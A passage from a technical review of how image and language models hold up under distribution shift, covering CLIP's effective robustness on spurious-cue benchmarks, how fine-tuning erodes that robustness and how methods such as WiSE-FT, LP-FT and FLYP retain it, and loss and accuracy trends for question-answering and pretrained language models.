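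Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective does not protect against strong background cues. They use nearly the same two-feature setting as Xue and colleagues, who found that contrastive training can help. The two results differ mainly in how strong the background signal is. In the earlier example, where cow and grass are equally strong signals, the contrastive model correctly classifies 69% of pictures in which the grass is misleading. The formula from Wang and colleagues also gives 69%, but this falls to 50% if the grass signal is 1.5 times as strong as the cow signal and to 31% if it is twice as strong. A contrastive loss may therefore help against weak shortcuts but fail against strong ones, and neither theory measures how strong the shortcuts in web photographs are.

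### Images without ImageNet's usual cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* is nearly the reverse of CounterAnimal, because an ImageNet network helped to find the cues. For each ImageNet class, the researchers picked out the five internal features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to recognising the class. People looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether the feature responded to the object or to something else. They found 630 spurious features, such as water for otters, across 357 classes.

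An image's spuriosity for its class is the average strength of those spurious features, each measured relative to the rest of the class:

spuriosity(x) = average over spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is how strongly image x activates feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. An otter on land would usually score lower than an otter in rippling water.

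*Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in each class and the ten with the lowest. All the models did 10 to 30% worse on the low-spuriosity images, which lack the usual cues. Zero-shot CLIP models were well above a line fitted through all the models. The paper's introduction names CLIP as the most biased family, but its detailed results show the opposite, so the introduction probably has the order reversed.

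CLIP's lead here is real for ImageNet's cues, but the test favours CLIP because an ImageNet network supplied the candidate features and most of the other models were trained on the same images. The models' class-by-class drops had an average pairwise correlation of 0.69, and zero-shot CLIP had the weakest correlations with the others. CLIP may therefore depend on different cues, which the ranking would not remove. The bias is probably milder than in CounterAnimal, since people checked the features and nobody selected images by whether a model got them wrong.

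*From What to How* (2025) used a different kind of test, which measured how well models separate true images of a class from misleading ones that contain only associated cues. CLIP had an advantage here too, doing better than linear classifiers, but it did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when an image contained text. Because CLIP classifies by comparing images with words, it can fail in ways that an ordinary classifier cannot.

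### Ten visual factors

Results are more mixed on test sets whose images were chosen without using a model. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models, mostly trained on ImageNet. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images by factors such as pose, background and colour. For each of ten factors, they calculated a model's effective robustness on the images with that factor, using its overall accuracy on ImageNet-X as the reference.

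CLIP models had higher effective robustness than the other models on six factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, objects that look smaller than usual, and objects that look larger than usual. They were less robust on pose and on partial views of an object, and followed about the same trend as the others on backgrounds. The background result fits the CounterAnimal estimate with 80 prompts, where CLIP was neither ahead nor behind.

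The six-of-ten result shows which kinds of image CLIP classifies relatively well, not whether it is more robust in general. The factor images all come from the validation set used to measure overall accuracy, so at equal overall accuracy, every additional image that CLIP classifies correctly has to be offset by an error on another image in the set. The images are also from ImageNet, so the result is little evidence of how well CLIP would classify images from a new camera or in a new style.

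Which changes a CLIP model handles well depends on its training data. Models trained on LAION did better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but worse on pose and background. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same trend, which agrees with earlier evidence that the source of the images matters more than their number. The weakness on pose is therefore not a fixed property of contrastive training, though its cause is unknown. In an earlier version of the study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, they speculate that altering images during training improves robustness to some factors and harms it on others.

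### Choosing a fairer set of shifts

An average over test sets depends heavily on which sets it includes. In OpenAI's comparison of CLIP and a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP leads by an average of 41 points across the five shifted sets. The lead falls to 33 points without ImageNet-A, and is only 6 points on ImageNetV2 alone. Adding several sets like CounterAnimal would also lower the average.

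Averaging over classes hides just as much variation. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the effect of missing cues varied about three times as much between classes as between models. In 15.7% of the classes, models did better without the cues. For example, images of car wheels often show a whole car, and models classify those images as a type of car.

A fairer test would fix the rules for choosing images before any model classifies them, as in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A test of backgrounds could use animals in places that are rare in both ImageNet and the web collection, and match the two groups on pose and object size. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether those places are rare in OpenAI's own data.

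If testers need models to find difficult images, they can select with each model family in turn and publish both results, as Wang and colleagues did with CounterAnimal-I. They should also select on one half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other. CounterAnimal has about 130 hard photographs per animal, so a gap of 5 points between two backgrounds can easily arise by chance. Splitting the photographs would remove that error but not the bias from shortcuts that a whole family shares, so testers also have to repeat the selection with another family.

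## How fine-tuning loses effective robustness and how much can be kept

Zero-shot CLIP is well above the ImageNet trend, but its ImageNet accuracy is modest. Developers who need higher accuracy usually fine-tune the model on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy then rises quickly, but most of its effective robustness disappears, at least on new photographs.

### CLIP after training on ImageNet

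The simplest form of fine-tuning keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and trains only a new last layer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that this slightly lowered average OOD accuracy, but the effect differed between test sets. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNetV2 but fell by 2 to 5 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

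Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repeated the experiment and also fine-tuned all the layers. The last column uses the ImageNetV2 line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
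| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | +5.8 |
| New last layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning all the layers improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points, but its effective robustness vanished because the trend predicts a gain of 12.2 points for the same rise in ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy fell on the other four sets. Even so, the fine-tuned model scored 79.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, which is 22 points above the best network trained without extra data in the 2020 testbed.

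### The rise and fall during training

Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss by testing models after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most were JFT-pretrained BiT networks, which have no text encoder. Their new last layer is untrained at first, so accuracy begins near chance both in and out of distribution. As training continued, effective robustness rose to a peak and then shrank. By the end it was gone on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

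Pretraining produced the peak in effective robustness at middling accuracy, and several factors affected its height. Random guessing can also push a weak model above the trend, but it doesn't explain this peak, because networks trained from random starting weights showed no significant effective robustness at the same accuracies.

- **Amount of pretraining data.** Networks pretrained on larger random fractions of JFT peaked higher on CIFAR-10.1, up to about 32 million pictures. The levelling off may have come from the fixed length of pretraining.
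- **Variety.** JFT generally gave higher peaks than the full ImageNet collection, which gave higher peaks than the standard 1,000 classes. These collections differ in size too, so the comparison doesn't isolate variety. An extra round of training on the 1,000 classes before CIFAR-10 cost about 1 point.
- **Difficulty of the fine-tuning pictures.** Training on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures gave more effective robustness than training on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy.

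The effect of data size agrees with what Ramanujan and colleagues found for pretraining followed by fine-tuning on wildlife photographs.

At its peak effective robustness, a JFT network also made different mistakes from standard models. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, and this network got about a tenth of those right, 237 pictures spread over 198 classes. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's mistakes had become more like those of the standard models.

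To test whether fine-tuning loses effective robustness because the model forgets its earlier training, the team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while continuing to show it ImageNet images. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to only 63%, compared with 39% without those images, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared. Keeping ImageNet's class list and gradually dropping the easy images didn't help either.

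### Distorted features

A different explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a model with two linear layers,

prediction = v · (Bx)

where B turns the input x into features and v, the last layer, turns the features into an answer. Training corrects B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Features in other directions stay as they were, while v changes for all of them.

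A toy example shows the damage. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced exactly that feature. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero, and v starts at 0.

1. If only the last layer learns, v rises to 1. The prediction is x₁ + x₂, which is right everywhere.
2. If both layers learn in very small steps, v rises and so does the feature's weight on x₁. They stop when their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and a weight of 1.27. The prediction is now x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits every training example but gets x₂ wrong by 21%.
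3. If the last layer learns alone first, v is already 1 when the other layer is released. There is no error left to correct, so the features don't change.

The third procedure, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), is the remedy Kumar and colleagues propose. They tested it on ten shifts, using CLIP for the ImageNet sets and other pretrained networks for some of the rest.

| Training | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
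|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Early stopping did not raise ordinary fine-tuning to the OOD accuracy of training only the last layer. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training. This agrees with their proof that the two-layer model has OOD error throughout training.

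The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one dataset of animal pictures, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the toy model would suggest. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much.

Distortion also can't explain the loss on ImageNetV2, because CLIP and the BiT networks both lost nearly all their effective robustness there when only the last layer changed and their features stayed fixed. Distortion can explain the further damage from training all the layers, such as CLIP's additional drop of 10.7 points on ImageNet-A.

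### Averaging the weights before and after

WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues introduced, leaves fine-tuning alone and repairs the result afterwards.

1. Take the zero-shot model's weights, θ₀, including a last layer made from the text vectors of the class names.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way to get new weights, θ₁.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, and average each pair of weights:

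θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is one network of the same size, so it takes no extra compute to run, and trying another α needs no retraining.

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | +1.8 |
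| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | −0.1 |

The averaged model beats the two models it combines on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Choosing the best α for each column would give 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the shifted average, so tuning α would gain little, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default.

Effective robustness alone would be a poor guide here. A classifier that chose between the two parent models at random for each image, with equal probability, would have 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 73.7% on ImageNetV2. Its ρ would be +3.1 points, higher than WiSE-FT's, although WiSE-FT is about 5 points more accurate on both sets.

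Both accuracies can rise because the fine-tuned and zero-shot models make different mistakes. In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose that for a photograph of a dog, the fine-tuned model scores "dog" 3 above "wolf", while the zero-shot model scores "wolf" 1 above "dog". The average favours "dog" by 1. If the two models' scores are swapped for a sketch of a dog, the average still favours "dog" by 1.

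This is roughly what happened. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift. When the two models disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's answer more often on every main shifted set except ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

This explanation is incomplete when fine-tuning changes all the layers, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives chance accuracy. Averaging probably works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in a region where the networks on the straight path to θ₁ remain accurate. Why that path often contains networks better than both θ₀ and θ₁ is an open question.

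WiSE-FT also improved two large models pretrained on other data. One of them, a vision transformer pretrained on JFT, had not learned from image-text pairs, so the method doesn't depend on CLIP's objective.

Averaging also makes it less risky to choose hyperparameters by ImageNet accuracy alone. In one comparison of ordinary fine-tuning, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart.

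### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with the standard classification loss. FLYP, the method Goyal, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and trains both encoders to match images with these texts. They compared FLYP with other methods on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, whose zero-shot accuracy is 68.3% on ImageNet and 58.7% on average over the five shifted sets.

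| Fine-tuning method | ID / OOD (%) | ID / OOD after weight averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 79.9 / 57.2 | 80.0 / 58.3 |
| All layers | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 |
| All layers, penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights | 81.6 / 57.9 | 82.2 / 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 |

Here α was chosen by ID validation accuracy, without using the shifted sets. FLYP with averaging is the best combination on both measures, but its lead over LP-FT with averaging may not be extra effective robustness. On a trend with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the higher ID accuracy alone would raise accuracy under shift from 61.8% to 63.1%.

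The "all layers" row also qualifies the distortion theory. That model started with CLIP's zero-shot last layer rather than a random one and still lost 3.9 points of OOD accuracy, so starting with a sensible last layer isn't enough to prevent the loss. LP-FT did much better, which suggests that it helps if the last layer already fits the ImageNet labels before the other layers are fine-tuned.

Goyal and colleagues could not find a single component that explains FLYP's success. Results got worse when they kept the text encoder but used the ordinary loss, or kept the contrastive loss but froze the text encoder. Using one text template instead of 80 made no difference. Stopping the loss from treating two pictures of the same class as a mismatch should have helped, but it lowered accuracy on a tissue-image task by 1.3 points. The team suspects that fine-tuning has to match pretraining exactly,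 but doesn't know why.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

WiSE-FT is still a standard comparison. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists these accuracies for ViT-B/16. The last column again uses the line from Andreassen and colleagues.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
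| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 50.1 | +6.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 45.1 | 36.6 | +0.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 51.6 | 47.6 | +1.2 |

With this smaller model, WiSE-FT recovers most of the loss on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but stays about 2.5 points below the zero-shot model on both.

Several newer methods add a penalty during fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) limits changes to the function the model computes, and reports higher OOD accuracy than FLYP and other methods on four CLIP models. The penalty in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) protects recognisable features in CLIP's image vectors. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) favours simpler functions, and reports gains over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. When a method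 improves accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, the in-distribution accuracy trend may account for part of the gain on the shifted sets. The papers also compare against different methods, so they don't show which is best overall.

### Failures that pretraining can repair

Effective robustness disappears on ImageNetV2 but partly survives on renditions, and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* offers a reason. It distinguishes shifts that introduce something new, such as night scenes for a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs, from shifts that only change how often familiar combinations occur, such as when the usual pairing of animals and backgrounds is reversed.

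For a one-layer classifier, the paper proves that fine-tuning ends at

final weights = w_data + w_start⊥

where w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data, and w_start⊥ is the part of the starting weights in directions those data lack. Pretraining can therefore affect how the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs, but full fine-tuning erases its influence on familiar ones. In the two-layer case that Kumar and colleagues studied, pretrained features in the missing directions also survive, but the changed last layer can misread them.

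Experiments with altered ImageNet pictures support the distinction. Fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model had substantial effective robustness when the test pictures had an unseen tint or were upside down. They had almost none when tint matched the class in training but not in testing, or when only the class frequencies changed.

For real pictures, the team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from each shifted set, then used it to separate pictures that could plausibly have come from ImageNet from those that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the effective robustness of 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models was much higher on the second group. On ImageNetV2 it was low on both groups, and the best model reached only 1.8 points, although the largest was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

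That ceiling applies only after fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP is much further above the trend, possibly because ImageNet is only partly an in-distribution test for a zero-shot model. Shi and colleagues found that the zero-shot lead on ImageNetV2 nearly vanished once they also accounted for accuracy on web images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may remove the same lead by making ImageNet part of the training distribution.

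### Preserving robustness or creating it

WiSE-FT raises OOD accuracy above the zero-shot model's but doesn't add effective robustness. Between the zero-shot model (α = 0) and the averaged model (α = 0.5), CLIP ViT-L/14's logit-scaled accuracy rises by 0.70 on ImageNet, 0.48 on ImageNetV2 and 0.04 to 0.16 on the other four sets. Unless the trends for those four are almost flat, the averaged model is closer than the zero-shot model to all five trends. On ImageNetV2, it keeps about two-fifths of the zero-shot model's distance from the trend.

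LP-FT and FLYP also start from a pretrained model and limit what fine-tuning destroys. None of these results shows a fine-tuning method lifting an ordinary ImageNet network above the trend. The robustness probably comes from the pretraining data, and these methods lose less of it as they raise ID accuracy. WiSE-FT also keeps positive effective robustness when measured against two reference sets, but it is unclear which reference sets suit an averaged model.

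Changing the fine-tuning data can add robustness that pretraining did not provide. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* reports that when CLIP was fine-tuned on CelebA to recognise blond hair, its accuracy on the worst-scoring group was about what the trend for networks trained from scratch predicts. Fine-tuning CLIP instead on 64 pictures, made up of photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed, gave both high accuracy and clear effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on such edited pairs were also above the trend, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining evidently helped CLIP apply what it learned from the women's pictures to men.

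## Whether the same pattern holds in language models

In image classification, most robustness interventions leave models on the accuracy trend, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is above it because of its training data, not language or the contrastive loss. Experiments with language models partly support both findings. Question-answering models mostly fall on one line after full fine-tuning, and pretraining data affects how well models transfer to other text far more than architecture does. There is much less evidence for chat models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data.

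### New test sets for question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did for text what ImageNetV2 had done for images. They started from SQuAD, a dataset where a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question with words from it. The score is F1, which gives partial credit. If the right answer is "three" and a model answers "three newspapers", half of its words are right (50% precision) and it includes every word of the right answer (100% recall). F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%.

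The team repeated SQuAD's procedure on four sources of text, so that little besides the source would change, and tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. Team members produced the human scores after practising on 500 questions.

| Source of new passages | Slope of the trend | R² | Average drop, models (points) | Average drop, people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
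| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People score well above the line on the three shifted sources, as they did on ImageNetV2. On Amazon reviews they scored 92.1, while a version of XLNet with the same SQuAD score, 95.1, scored 81.7. But another version of XLNet, with 94.9 on SQuAD, scored 85.7. Two ordinary models with nearly the same ID score can therefore differ by 4 points under shift, so a lead of that size for a single model is weak evidence of robustness.

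Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of them, Delphi, was substantially above the trend line on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many others showed little or no gain.

### How a model learns the task

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, evaluating over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the ID set, and the OOD score was the average F1 on the other 15. They used fully fine-tuned models as the baseline for comparing other ways of adapting a pretrained language model to the task.

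| Method | What the model learns from | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All of SQuAD; updates every weight and adds a layer that marks the answer | On the line, as the baseline |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | All of SQuAD; updates a small set of weights | No noticeable change |
| RXF and FreeLB, meant to improve robustness | All of SQuAD | On the line |
| Few-shot fine-tuning with an added layer | 16 to 1,024 examples | Close to the line |
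| Few-shot fine-tuning with a prompt | 16 to 1,024 examples; the model writes its answer as text | Above |
| In-context learning | One or four examples in the prompt; no weights change | Well above |
| Zero-shot | No examples | Well above |

The paper plots these gains without listing their sizes, but one comparison shows roughly how large they are. Although the best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, their average OOD scores were similar, so the in-context model lost much less under shift.

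Few-shot models with an added layer also score lower on SQuAD but stay close to the line, so low ID scores alone do not explain the gain. The choice of reference set might explain part of the gain, since SQuAD is ID for models fine-tuned on it but not for zero-shot models.

Fine-tuning reduces effective robustness in language models, as it does in CLIP. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell.

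Some datasets are exceptions to these averages. Among the zero-shot and in-context models, only the larger GPT-J and OPT-175B had an advantage on SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions. On DROP, the trend line bends, and scores rise rapidly once a model passes about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

These results support the finding about interventions better than the one about data. Architecture and size made no clear difference, although the models' pretraining text also differed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) likewise found that question-answering models fell on the same line after fine-tuning, even when their pretraining collections differed. The paper suggests that the collections were too similar to produce separate trends. Fine-tuning may also have removed earlier differences.

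### Predicting one loss from another

Pretraining offers a more direct test of the data. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Researchers can check whether a model's loss on one collection of text predicts its loss on another.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that it does. If L_x is a model's loss on text like its training data and L_y is its loss on a test, then

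L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach with unlimited size and training. K and κ are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes, L_y − E_y plotted against L_x − E_x is a straight line with slope κ, so this curve corresponds to the accuracy trend. A model whose test loss is below the curve would correspond to one with positive effective robustness.

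The training data still limit how well a model can do. As models trained mostly on English web text improved on English, their gains on computer code shrank. The fitted curves level off at a loss on code well above that of models trained on code.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which factors shift the curve. They fitted it to between 200 and 800 checkpoints (saved stages of training) for each set-up, then changed one factor, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They did not have every combination of data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so they tested each of these by comparing models that matched on the other two. They measured loss in bits per byte of text because tokenizers produce tokens of different lengths.

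| Factor | Settings compared | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Transformers (Llama, GPT) and Mamba, a state-space model | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Size | 59 to 420 million parameters in the models they trained | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
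| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |

The areas cover an interval 2 bits per byte wide, so changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average. No other factor moved it by more than about 0.01.

The team also compared individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The table gives the average loss per token of models with about 420 million parameters on five general text collections and on five multiple-choice tests.

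| Architecture and pretraining data | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu have the same validation loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model's test loss is 0.74 lower. More than four-fifths of that difference comes from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, so it probably resembles those questions more closely than C4 does. On two of the other four tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, the C4 model does slightly better.

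Without MMLU, the Llama models' average gap shrinks to about 0.16, no larger than the gap between Llama and Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu. The fitted curves use many more checkpoints than these pairs, so they are better evidence that data matter more than architecture. But the pairs suggest that a dataset's benefit depends on the test, as it did for CLIP models trained on different web sources.

Some downloaded models deviated noticeably from the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. They did not test this, so some design choices may matter more than the table suggests. They also point to earlier work in which gradually adding layers to a model during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy.

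Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss had similar capabilities even when their architectures were randomised, as long as the pretraining data mix stayed fixed. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task, whether they trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Paraphrasing changes the wording but adds little new content, so this result is little evidence about the effect of text from a new source.

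### Why loss curves are not effective robustness

Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no paired in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 use different images for the same task, but C4 and HellaSwag differ in both text and task. A curve relating loss on C4 to loss on HellaSwag therefore describes transfer from general text to a particular test, and a low loss on that test may reflect training on similar material.

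A lower loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, these studies measure the loss on the correct answer alone. This loss changes smoothly even for models that answer at chance, but it leaves out how probable each wrong answer is. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, and that of a wrong answer from 15% to 30%. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still picks the wrong answer.

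Trends in task performance are less reliable than the loss curves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results relating pretraining loss to task performance and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A baseline fitted in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

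Chat models have no agreed ID test set, and outsiders cannot build one that matches the training data without access to that data. Developers disclose little even about overlap between the training data and the tests they report. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 published results on public test sets without adequate information about this overlap.

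Leaked test questions can distort effective robustness in either direction. If leaked ID questions raise an ordinary model's ID accuracy from 76% to 80%, the OOD accuracy predicted by the invented line used earlier rises by 5.2 points, so the model's effective robustness falls from zero to −5.2. Leaked OOD questions would raise effective robustness instead.

Leaked test questions do less damage if they help all models about equally, because the fitted line then shifts along with the models' scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found roughly this in 47 publicly released models. That finding is less reassuring when a new model trained on leaked questions is compared with an older baseline that was not.

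A drop on rewritten questions is also hard to interpret. *ThinkBench* (2025) compared reasoning models on original and altered problems and attributed the drops partly to leakage. The drop was smaller for a 2024 mathematics contest than for problems from earlier years, which supports that reading. But without a trend relating accuracy on the original and altered problems, the comparison cannot separate the effect of leakage from the drop that an ordinary model with the same original score would have.

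### Tests of fine-tuned models since 2025

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) uses the closest recent counterpart to effective robustness. The researchers fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they predicted each out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the in-distribution (ID) score and kept the residual, which is effective robustness under another name. They then checked whether a positive residual on one OOD set came with a positive one on another.

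There was no consistent relation. Two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The published version, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026), added a third model family, SmolLM, and reached the same conclusion. An advantage on one shifted set is therefore poor evidence of general robustness. However, the residuals come from stages of the same training runs, so they may vary less systematically than differences between separately built models.

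Fine-tuning commercial chat models can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy, which is worse than the trend predicts. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on natural language inference. ID accuracy rose substantially, but accuracy on difficult OOD sets fell by 5.1% and 11.0%.

For models that answer questions about images, *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) gives raw scores that allow a rough comparison. FTP and SPD are fine-tuning methods that limit how far weights move from their pretrained values.

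| Model and method | ID score (%) | Average OOD score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B, zero-shot | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| PaliGemma-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.8 | 49.3 |
| PaliGemma-3B, FTP | 95.4 | 53.7 |
| PaliGemma-3B, SPD | 95.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-7B, zero-shot | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-7B, WiSE-FT | 60.5 | 32.0 |

PaliGemma scores the same ID with SPD as with ordinary fine-tuning but 4 points higher OOD, so SPD gives it higher effective robustness regardless of the trend. This agrees with the image results, where restrained fine-tuning preserved more of what the models gained from pretraining. WiSE-FT did badly with LLaVA, probably because the zero-shot model got almost every question wrong on this test.

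*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures the effect of distribution shift without an accuracy trend. It divides real user prompts into 192 pairs of ID and OOD sets and compares each model fine-tuned on ID prompts with one fine-tuned on the OOD prompts. Both models are evaluated on the same OOD test, so a harder test is not mistaken for a lack of robustness. The difference in their scores shows how much a model loses by not having trained on OOD prompts, but not whether it does better than other models with the same ID score.
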